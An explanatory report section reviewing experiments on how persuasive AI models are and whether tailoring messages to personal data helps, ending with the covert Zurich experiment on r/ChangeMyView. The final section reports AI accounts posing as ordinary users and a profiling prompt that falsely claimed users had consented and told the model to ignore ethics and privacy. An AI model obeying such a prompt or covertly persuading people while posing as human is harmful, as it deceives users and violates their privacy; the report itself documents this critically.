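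### Models as stand-in readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask a language model to play the reader. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how well eight models do this. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. Each model played the poster and judged, one reply at a time, whether the poster's view had changed.

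The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Their scores on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. GPT-5.5 did best. Some of the errors come from the deltas, because a reply can go without one when the poster never read it, and no judge could predict that from the text.

The models' errors also followed patterns. GLM-4.7 mostly judged successful replies unpersuasive, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly judged unsuccessful ones persuasive. The models agreed with each other considerably more than with people, so polling several of them won't fix the problem. People tended to favour replies that introduced something new, while the models preferred replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. A sender who used such a model to choose among drafts might therefore discard a new argument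 that would have worked.

Automated tests of how persuasive a model is have similar weaknesses. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests on the same 15 models. Seven of the tests require a target to persuade, and GPT-4.1 mini was the target in all seven. Eight tests gave stable results, but the average correlation between their rankings was only 0.25, and it was zero for the five most capable models. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another.

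Some persuasion tests measure a model's willingness to argue as well as its ability, so a low score is poor evidence that the model can't persuade. In one test, models have to argue for a false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

### Signatures and donations

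Campaigns usually want people to act, and a changed answer on a questionnaire is only a step towards that. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured action in two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both. In each experiment, the researchers assigned every participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then chatted for about seven minutes with a model instructed to win their signature without revealing that aim. The control group, about a fifth of the participants, talked to a model about a neutral topic such as recycling.

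People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate web page, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, which had 8,000 participants, talking to the persuasive model raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation 8 pence more of their bonus, and were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when they could move the money to another charity. They did slightly more of a tedious clicking task that raised money for it, but this effect was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. In the second experiment, which had 9,950 participants and used newer models, signing rose by 19.7 points and the share of people who directed a small donation to the organisation rose by 6.1 points.

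The second experiment also compared eight strategies. In one, the model supplied facts about the issue. In another, it helped people plan exactly when and how they would act, and in a third it led them from small commitments to larger ones. Four others used emotion, anticipated regret, people's image of themselves as someone who acts, or evidence that individual actions make a difference. The eighth, a combined strategy, let the model choose freely among the other seven.

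All eight strategies increased petition signing, by between 16.2 and 23.7 points. The combined strategy increased it most and facts about the issue increased it least, although facts were among the best ways of changing attitudes. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.18. In the first experiment, it was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt type.

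The strategies that changed attitudes did not reliably change behaviour, but these correlations alone are weak evidence that the two are unrelated. With only eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is still possible. The finding that facts did poorly at changing behaviour is more convincing, because it has a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, and who therefore didn't need more facts but may have needed a push to act.

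Older research, based on a far broader body of evidence, gives a different picture. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) draws on 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, and finds their relative effectiveness "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But a conversation that ends with a request for a signature is different from a message that people only read, and neither result establishes how tailoring affects behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues include personalised versus generic messaging among the comparisons that researchers need to repeat with behavioural measures.

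Signing a petition also takes about as little effort as any political act, and the researchers doubt that such engagement would be easy to get outside a paid survey.

### Comparing like with like

Comparing tailored AI with human writers can't isolate the tailoring effect, because the result also includes the difference between generic AI and people:

tailored AI − human = (tailored AI − generic AI) + (generic AI − human).

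Suppose a human's reply moves readers 5 points, a generic AI reply 8 and a tailored AI reply 9. The tailored reply beats the human's by 4 points, but tailoring adds only 1 of them. This distinction matters when interpreting the debate trial by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, which is best known for showing that an AI with personal information could succeed against human debaters.

When studies compare AI with human persuasion, the messages often differ in other ways too. The immigration experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le included a campaign video, which raised support by 13.5 points, about 7 fewer than the models did. But the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. The models may have done better because they could answer objections, or just because they took up more of people's time.

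*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuasiveness from seven studies. The average difference was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations, but results varied widely between studies. Some studies used conversations and others single messages, and two comparisons relied on ratings of persuasiveness. Only one comparison involved a personalised AI, so the average provides almost no evidence on whether personalisation works.

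A comparison between two versions of the same AI can be misleading if their prompts differ in more than the personal information. When the chatbot in Wei and colleagues' study received heart-rate and pupil readings, it was also told to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. Only 68% of its replies then contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. This more assertive style, rather than the readings, may have made it more persuasive. A better generic condition would keep the instruction to choose a suitable tone and remove only the readings.

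### Points and odds

The same result can look small or large depending on how researchers report it. Suppose 40% of people change their minds after a generic reply and 55% after a tailored one. The share who change their minds rises by 15 percentage points, or 37.5%. The odds, meaning the number who change their minds divided by the number who don't, rise by 83%, from 40/60 (0.67) to 55/45 (1.22). This does not mean that 83% more people changed their minds.

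An increase in odds is hard to interpret without the starting percentage, because the same increase can correspond to very different numbers of people. If only 4% change their minds after the generic reply, raising the odds by 83% brings the share to 7.1%, a gain of about 3 percentage points instead of 15.

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with the sensor readings and 26% of those without. The difference is 27 percentage points, or about double the rate, and the paper reports it as 3.20 times the odds. The average opinion moved only 0.57 points further with the readings, on a seven-point scale.

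### How many people it takes

The effect of tailoring is likely to be small because it is the difference between two messages that may both persuade people. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 kinds of variation in messages, such as different ways of framing an appeal. The typical correlation between which version people saw and how far it persuaded them was about 0.10. If answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is a difference of about 5 points between versions.

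A study needs enough people to distinguish such a difference from chance. With *n* people in each group and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the groups' averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). By the usual convention, a result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a study to have an 80% chance of getting there, the true difference, δ, has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

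*n* per group ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

If tailoring adds 1 point to a message's effect and the standard deviation is 25 points, a study needs 2 × 2.8² × 25² = 9,800 people per group to detect that difference. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting a generic message's 8-point effect takes only about 150 people per group.

A study with 150 people per group can thus show convincingly that AI persuades, yet be almost useless for measuring the effect of tailoring. Its margin of error would be 5.7 points either way, so it could find "no significant benefit" even if the real benefit were several points. Any significant estimate of the benefit would have to be at least 5.7 points, nearly six times the true effect of 1 point.

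A study needs far fewer participants if it also asks for their opinions beforehand. If their earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the earlier answers account for 0.8² = 64% of the variance in the later ones. Adjusting for the earlier answers leaves 36% of the variance, so the study needs 0.36 × 9,800 ≈ 3,500 people per group.

Researchers long avoided asking participants for their opinions before trying to persuade them, because people might stick to their first answer to be consistent. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without this earlier question in six studies and found that they generally gave the same results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated the comparison with 13,163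 Americans and found that asking beforehand shrank effects slightly. They still recommend it, since the gain in precision usually outweighs the small bias.

A study can use fewer participants by showing everyone both messages, half of them in one order and half in the other. But the first message may still affect people when they answer questions about the second. Liu and Zhang (2026) show in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* that this leftover effect does not bias the estimate if it is the same on average in both orders. Otherwise, the estimate is off by half the difference. For example, if the leftover effect of a tailored message is 1 point larger than that of a generic one, a true tailoring effect of 1 point will be estimated as 0.5.

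Testing the data for such leftover effects first is unreliable, because that test is weaker than the test for the main effect. Liu and Zhang recommend using knowledge of the subject to argue that the leftover effects should be equal, and reporting how large a difference between them would overturn the result. That argument would be hard to make if both replies addressed the same political question, and easier if they addressed different ones.

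### Readers who never reply

Most of these measures concern the person a message addresses, but a reply on a public forum may have hundreds of other readers. These readers leave no record of what they thought before or after reading it, and researchers usually can't control who opens the thread. Only some readers vote on comments, and their votes may reflect what they already believed.

*Echoes of Norms* (2026) studied bystanders who read a chatbot's replies to hateful posts. The bystanders found the bot credible but not strongly persuasive, and often thought its reasoning was shallow or "too AI-like". These findings are impressions of the bot, so they have the same drawbacks as other ratings.

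*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) offers a way to measure how onlookers' opinions change. It places 25 participants, who may be people or models, on a five-by-five grid, shows them their neighbours' statements without revealing which came from AI, and lets them revise their own over several rounds. The researchers control who sees which statements, so they can follow an opinion as it spreads. But they also stop participants from switching browser tabs, which people on a forum are free to do.

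A simpler experiment on tailored replies would show people copies of a real thread that differ only in whether the reply is tailored to the original poster, generic or missing. This would measure the effect on onlookers, which could well differ from the effect on the poster. For example, a reply about hospital parking may suit a poster who drives her husband to hospital but not interest other readers. If tailoring moves her 1 point further but moves each of 200 onlookers 0.1 points less, the sender gains 1 point of agreement from her and loses a total of 20 among the onlookers.

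## What controlled experiments show about tailoring

The first experiments on tailoring used single messages and produced mixed results on whether it helps. Later experiments also used debates and conversations. In the largest, with almost 77,000 participants, using personal information made AI more persuasive by less than half a percentage point.

### Single messages

In 2024, Matz and colleagues published seven small studies, with 1,788 participants in total, in which people judged messages that ChatGPT had written for particular personalities, political leanings or moral outlooks. They reported that messages had more influence when they suited the reader. The evidence is weaker because participants mostly rated the messages, and because some comparisons set a message that suited the reader against one written for the opposite type of person, as with the 2017 beauty ads.

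Simchon and colleagues also found a benefit that year, using political ads that ChatGPT had reworded to suit the reader's personality. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes this benefit as slight.

Hackenburg and Margetts ran a larger and stricter test with 8,587 people. They gave GPT-4 each person's stated demographics and politics, and it wrote a message on the spot about one of four political issues. They then measured agreement with the claim itself. Generic messages raised agreement by 6.2 points and tailored ones by 4.8. The difference could easily be chance (P = 0.23), but it is the opposite of what microtargeting is meant to achieve.

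In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues reached a similar result on two more issues. They recruited 1,862 Americans for an experiment on immigration and 1,819 for one on political topics in schools, and had GPT-4 argue against each person's view. Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to their survey answers. Two more groups had a six-turn conversation with the model, which either argued directly or conducted a "motivational interview", asking questions meant to help people find their own reasons to change.

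Most of these approaches moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message did no better than the generic one, and the motivational interview was the weakest and least consistent of the four. The researchers calculate that they could reliably have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points, so tailoring may still have had a smaller benefit.

The researchers also used a model to summarise each message's main argument in one sentence. GPT-4's tailored and generic messages differed in wording, but their arguments were largely the same. The experiment is therefore a good test of tailored presentation but a poorer test of choosing the reason that matters most to a particular person.

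### Debating GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports the best-known result in favour of tailoring. In a trial with a 2 × 2 × 3 design, 900 participants debated live against either a person or GPT-4. The opponent either had or lacked personal information about the participant, and the topic was one on which people tend to hold weak, moderate or strong opinions.

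In the 2024 working paper, which covers the first 820 participants, people first stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The experiment then randomly assigned them an opponent, a topic and a side, so some had to defend a position they rejected. Topics ranged from whether to keep the penny to whether colleges should consider race in admissions. Each side had four minutes to open, three to rebut and three to conclude. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

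GPT-4 with personal information did better than human opponents. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time. The journal article also gives this as 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement after the debate, with a 95% confidence interval from 26.0% to 160.7%. These are two ways of writing one result, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of

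1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

Neither figure means that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64% of its opponents.

Part of that advantage may come from GPT-4 itself rather than from tailoring. The original article compared GPT-4 with and without the personal information and reported a statistically significant difference (P = 0.04), but that figure was a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) replaced it with P = 0.07. The odds were 48.7% higher with personal information, but the confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher.

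Because odds ratios multiply, the advantage over human opponents splits into two parts:

1.81 ≈ 1.22 × 1.49.

The 1.22 is generic GPT-4's advantage over people, and the 1.49 is what personal information added. The estimate for tailoring is larger but uncertain. Converted to probabilities as above, its interval runs from a tailored GPT-4 beating a generic one 49% of the time to 69%, which is compatible with no benefit or a very large one. Each GPT-4 condition had only about 150 debates, and Salvi and colleagues now advise caution in crediting the advantage to personalisation. Articles written before the correction that cite the trial as proof that personal data makes GPT-4 more persuasive rely on a claim the researchers have withdrawn.

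Human debaters did not measurably benefit from having the same information. In the 2024 working paper, participants tended to move further from their human opponent's side when the opponent had this information, though this could be due to chance.

### Conversations

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to a real campaign, using the 2025 Polish presidential election. They had models argue for one of the two leading candidates, Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. Besides the standard version, they tested one that did not personalise its arguments, one that avoided facts and one that avoided specifics.

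Talking to a model that favoured Trzaskowski made people 9.5 points more likely to say they would vote for him, and a model that favoured Nawrocki had the same kind of effect, at 6.3 points. Neither effect differed significantly between versions of the model, including the non-personalised one.

Personalisation appeared to matter for one other outcome, the stated likelihood of voting among Trzaskowski's supporters, but the likeliest explanation is that the group given the standard model happened to score high. The standard model raised that likelihood by 4.4 points, and the effect was 5.2 points smaller without personalisation, which eliminated it. But the effect was also 6.0 points smaller without specifics and perhaps 3.6 points smaller without facts, so every change to the standard model seemed to weaken it by a similar amount. The standard model also did not raise the stated likelihood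 of voting among Nawrocki's supporters.

Some experiments on tailored AI can't measure the effect of tailoring because they don't include an untailored conversation for comparison. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,877 Americans either to talk with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to have no conversation. The model was given each person's answers to a questionnaire about moral values and instructed to argue from the values they cared about most. For instance, someone who valued fairness heard about unequal treatment at work. Warmth towards transgender people rose by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale, but most of the gain had faded a week later.

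Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that without a generic conversation for comparison, they can't separate the effect of matching people's values from the effect of having a persuasive conversation at all. They did find that attitudes changed more when the model's arguments matched the person's values more closely. This suggests that matching may help, but the participants themselves influenced how close the match was. Someone already open to the case may talk more freely about their values, which gives the model more to match, and that person would probably have been easier to persuade anyway.

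By far the most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political claims, for about nine minutes on average. The researchers tried three ways of tailoring:

- They put the person's initial rating of the claim into the model's prompt, along with the person's own explanation of that rating.
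- They fine-tuned models on earlier conversations that came with this information and nine further facts about the participant, such as age, ideology and party.
- They trained a scorer on the same personal data and had it pick the most promising of several possible replies at each turn.

Averaged over all the methods, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to the 8.5-point effect of untailored persuasion, a real but small increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments.

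### Tailoring that misfires

Participants in these conversations supplied their own details, so the models had accurate profiles. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) tested the effect of a wrong profile by showing people messages meant for somebody else.

In two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, each person saw six short appeals for cancer charities, laid out like posts on X, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. GPT-4.5 wrote three of the appeals and people wrote the other three. Each set contained a generic appeal, one tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one tailored to the reader's opposite. For example, for a religious conservative man over 55, the last of these would be an appeal written for a young, left-wing, non-religious woman.

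In the first experiment, tailored appeals did not raise donations significantly more than generic ones, and false tailoring reduced donations. In the second, tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic appeals and 11.0% for falsely tailored ones. Both experiments used the same GPT-4.5 appeals, so better AI writing can't explain the gain in the second.

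On a seven-point scale of persuasiveness, however, participants in the second experiment rated GPT-4.5's generic appeals 4.94, its tailored ones 4.93 and its falsely tailored ones 4.55. False tailoring did not significantly lower the ratings of appeals written by people. Perhaps the human writers made less use of the description of their audience, so a false description affected their appeals less.

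The earlier rule, that tailoring helps on average when the profile is right with a probability above *l* / (*g* + *l*), can be applied to these results. Donations in the second experiment give a gain from a good fit, *g*, of 2.6 and a loss from a bad one, *l*, of 0.1, so a profile would need to be right only 4% of the time. The ratings of GPT-4.5's appeals give a *g* of zero, so no profile would be accurate enough. Neither result is a reliable guide for a campaign, because the stakes were a few cents and the six appeals competed for the same ten cents, so a tailored appeal could gain simply by looking better than the others. The false profiles were also wrong about nearly everything, whereas a model that infers a profile from old comments is more likely to get one or two traits wrong.

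Even accurate information can make a reply worse. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) tested counterspeech, or replies that challenge hateful or abusive posts. Llama 2 13B, a small and now very old model, answered each of 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit in 36 ways. Some versions of the model were given the preceding messages in the thread, some were given ten of the commenter's old posts or a summary of twenty, and some had been fine-tuned on Reddit conversations or on collections of counterspeech. Almost 4,800 people rated replies from seven of the versions.

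The unmodified model did best when its prompt included the thread and the old posts. Raters thought these replies were more suitable than the baseline's and more likely to bring the commenter back to civil discussion. But when a separate group of raters also saw the thread and a summary of the commenter, only the version given the thread without personal history had a significant advantage in persuading the commenter. The evidence that old posts helped is therefore weak. The replies that used them were also about a third longer than the baseline's, which may have made them look more thorough.

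All four fine-tuned versions that people rated did worse than the baseline, although they sounded more human. Two were fine-tuned on ordinary Reddit exchanges to sound like the forum, as community-aligned replies do. In the version that also used the thread and the user's history, 91% of replies did nothing to moderate the discussion, and 9% were toxic. About a fifth of the Reddit exchanges in the training data were toxic, so the model learned the forum's toxicity along with its style. A sender who fine-tunes only on comments that earned deltas should get fewer toxic replies.

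Cima and colleagues asked onlookers to guess whether a reply would work on somebody else, which is very different from measuring attitude change. They also cite a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which contextualised replies to hateful posts increased toxicity, while a generic warning reduced hateful posting.

### Why the results conflict

| Study | What the tailoring used | Format and measure | Tailored compared with generic |
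|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Single message, agreement | 1.4 points lower, not significant |
| Argyle and colleagues | Survey answers about traits and beliefs | Single message, agreement | No significant difference |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | Demographics and politics | Debate, agreement | 48.7% higher odds, not significant |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, in some methods also demographics and politics | Conversation, agreement | 0.43 points higher |
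| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Short appeal, donations | No significant gain |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Short appeal, donations | 2.6% of the bonus higher |
| Cima and colleagues, best version with user history | Thread and ten old posts | Single reply, onlookers' ratings | Higher on some ratings |

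The four experiments that measured agreement conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the true benefit is 0.43 points. With the same assumptions as in the earlier calculation, a study that asks for opinions beforehand needs about 3,500 people per group to detect a 1-point difference, so for 0.43 points it needs

3,500 / 0.43² ≈ 19,000 people per group.

Only the largest study comes close to that. Hackenburg and Margetts's result implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so their interval runs from roughly −3.6 to +0.8, which includes 0.43. Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect effects below 1.5 points, and the corrected interval from the debates is wide enough to include almost any effect. All four results are consistent with a small benefit.

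Sample size doesn't fully explain the differences in results, because the studies also gave the models different kinds of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues gave their models people's own explanations of their views, which ought to be a far better guide to what persuades them than demographics, but the benefit of tailoring still stayed below 1 point. None of the experiments gave a model a long posting history and then measured whether the reader's own attitude changed.

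How much tailoring helps also depends on the strength of the generic message it is compared with. A generic message from a capable model will already use the arguments that work on most people, which leaves tailoring little to improve. Tailoring can help much more when the generic message is weak.

The measured effect of tailoring can also depend on the outcome chosen, but not in a consistent direction. Matz and colleagues found gains mainly in ratings, and Hackenburg and Margetts found none in attitudes, which might suggest that people rate tailored messages more highly without being persuaded by them. Caffier and colleagues' second experiment found something closer to the reverse. Tailored appeals in general drew higher donations, but GPT-4.5's tailored appeals were not rated more highly.

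### What persuades more than tailoring

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested several other ways of making AI more persuasive. The baselines differ somewhat from row to row, so the comparison is rough.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies, OpenAI and xAI models | 0.63 |
| Training the model with ten times as much computation | 1.59 |
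| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies, Llama models | 2.32 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

Picking among replies helped the commercial models much less than the Llama models. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' replies are more alike, which would leave the scorer less to choose from.

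The instruction to use facts and evidence made the AI more persuasive than seven other prompts did, including a plain request to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend on understanding the individual did worse than that plain request: moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which uses sympathetic questions and personal stories.

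The successful changes all increased information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When prompted to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate. Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. At that rate, tailoring replies to who someone is and what they think adds about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

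The researchers randomly assigned the prompts but not the number of claims, so the extra claims may not have caused the whole difference. A model prompted to be informative may also sound more confident or better organised. Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts more directly during the 2025 Canadian election. Their standard model raised the share of people who said they would vote for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, by 7.2 points. When the model was told to avoid facts and evidence, the rise was 2.5 points. They found no such difference for his opponent, Mark Carney.

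Claims also help to explain why AI is more persuasive than expert humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters could choose their issues, research them in advance and win £1,000 bonuses, yet AI moved people's attitudes 6.0 points further than the debaters did.

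Some debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at key moments. This coaching helped, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. They drew level only when the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. It normally sent 294 words within a second. When it was limited to about 55 words every minute and a half, much like the debaters, it lost 4.2 points, and its average number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

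Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims they made accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference between AI and people. The restriction changed speed, length and content at once, so it can't show by itself which of them mattered. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, which is evidence against the idea that the AI was more persuasive just because it wrote more.

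AI also outperformed people at raising money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children, and gave participants a £1 bonus that they could keep or donate to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person. Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had told to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, raised them by 21.3 pence. Canvassers normally work face to face, but in this experiment they had to type, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI would raise more than canvassers working in person.

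It is still unclear why making more claims should persuade more people. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also suggest that with more claims, people are more likely to encounter the argument they are most receptive to. This would make volume a substitute for tailoring. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of really mattering to a particular reader, the chance that at least one of *n* claims did would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 27% for 3 claims, 72% for 12 and 98% for 37. A profile that picks out the right argument would therefore help someone who can make only three claims far more than someone who can make 37, who would almost always include such an argument anyway.

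### Does every conversation adapt to the person?

Even without a profile, a generic chatbot can adapt to what a person types. If a woman tells it that she drives her husband to hospital, it can talk about hospital visits. The 0.43 points therefore measure only what advance information adds to what the person reveals in the conversation. The full effect of adapting to someone could be much larger, and might even account for most of the roughly 3 points by which conversations beat written messages.

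This reading of the 0.43 points is right. But if adapting to people were worth several points, the gain should be clearest in single messages, where the generic version is written without any information about the reader. Hackenburg and Margetts found no gain there, and neither did Argyle and colleagues. The best counterargument is that both studies relied on survey data, which reveals less about a person than their own words in a conversation.

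Other results make a large undetected benefit from tailoring less likely. In most of the human conversations in the expert study, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, open questions or their partner's values than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. In Argyle and colleagues' experiments, the motivational interview followed the participant's own thinking most closely and worked least well. The direct conversations, in which the AI could answer objections, did no better than one generic message. However, those exchanges took a few minutes at most, and the nine-minute conversations in the larger study were clearly more persuasive than a written message.

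A fairer test would compare a conversation with a single message containing as many claims. If the conversation were still more persuasive, adaptation would be a likely reason.

Much of this doesn't apply to someone replying on a forum, because the post already gives its author's opinion and often the reasons for it. A profile helps only if it adds to that. But an account posing as a person also faces limits like those the researchers imposed on the AI. It can't send 300 words within a second without looking automated, and it may get only one comment. With room for three or four claims, choosing the right ones ought to matter more than it did in these long conversations.

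## The covert field experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested how well AI persuades people on a real forum. They posed as ordinary members of r/ChangeMyView and posted tailored, generic or community-aligned replies to other members' opinions. The recipients didn't know that they were in an experiment or that AI had written the replies.

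### The forum and its deltas

Kal Turnbull, a Scottish teenager whose friends all held similar views, started r/ChangeMyView in 2013. It now has about 1.1 million visitors a week. Anyone who posts an opinion there has to start answering challengers within three hours. Every direct reply to the post must dispute or question some part of it. People replying further down may agree with the poster or argue with each other.

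Members treat the deltas they earn for changing a poster's view as an honour, and the forum shows them beside each username.

*Can AI Change Your View?*, an interim write-up of the experiment, illustrates the system with a thread on whether teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter objected that paying the physics teacher more than the English teacher would cause resentment. The poster awarded a delta for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which falls short of giving up the idea. A second delta went to someone who suggested paying all teachers more.

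### How the accounts produced a reply

The researchers first removed posts that their models couldn't answer from their training. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, search the web and reject any post that required knowledge of events after December 2023. The experiment began in the month of a US presidential election, so this filter probably removed many posts about current politics. The remaining topics included whether pit bulls are more aggressive than other dogs and whether living with one's parents could ease the housing crisis.

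Software then randomly assigned each post to one of the three kinds of reply. It randomised within groups of posts with similar topics and reading difficulty, so that each kind of reply went to a similar mix of posts.

For each tailored reply, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions, which listed clues to look for, such as regional slang or mentions of a first job, and allowed the model to answer "unknown". The instructions also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, "so do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

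The model that wrote the reply received the post and the five guesses about the poster, but not the poster's old comments, so the tailoring was limited. For example, if the poster had complained in an old comment that her council never publishes its calculations, the model could not use that complaint in its reply.

The researchers generated 16 draft replies for each post. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to write the generic and tailored drafts. The community-aligned drafts all came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

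Another model then compared the drafts in pairs and eliminated the loser each time until one was left. With 16 drafts this takes four rounds, and the best draft has to win all of them. Suppose the judge prefers it 68% of the time, which is how often the best predictor in Park and colleagues' study ranked a successful comment above an unsuccessful one. The best draft then wins the tournament with a probability of

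0.68⁴ ≈ 0.21.

The best of the 16 drafts would go out only about one time in five, compared with one time in 16 if the pick were random.

A researcher read each winning reply to check that it wasn't harmful. A semi-automated account then posted it after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes and never less than 10.

### What the replies achieved

The interim results cover four months, during which the accounts commented on 1,061 posts. The researchers discarded every post that had since been deleted, leaving 478.

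| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta | 95% confidence interval | Share of regular commenters with a lower rate | Share of experts with a lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, tailored | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| AI, community-aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| People | 2.7% | 2–3% | | |

The regular commenters had posted at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. The experts had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began.

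The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported these figures under a heading about personalised AI having the highest persuasive power. Personalised AI did have the highest rate, by 1.2 percentage points. The researchers didn't publish the number of posts in each condition, but an even split of the 478 posts would give about 160 each, which also fits the width of their intervals. On that assumption, the personalised replies earned about 29 deltas and the generic ones about 27.

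Two deltas are well within what chance would produce. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.180 × 0.820 / 160 + 0.168 × 0.832 / 160) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the tailoring effect runs from roughly −7 to +10 points. Tailoring might have cut the success rate by two fifths or raised it by more than half.

A study would need about 15,600 usable posts per condition to reliably detect a true difference of 1.2 points, according to the formula for sample size. Collecting that many at the experiment's pace would have taken the researchers almost 22 years, even if they had dropped the community-aligned condition.

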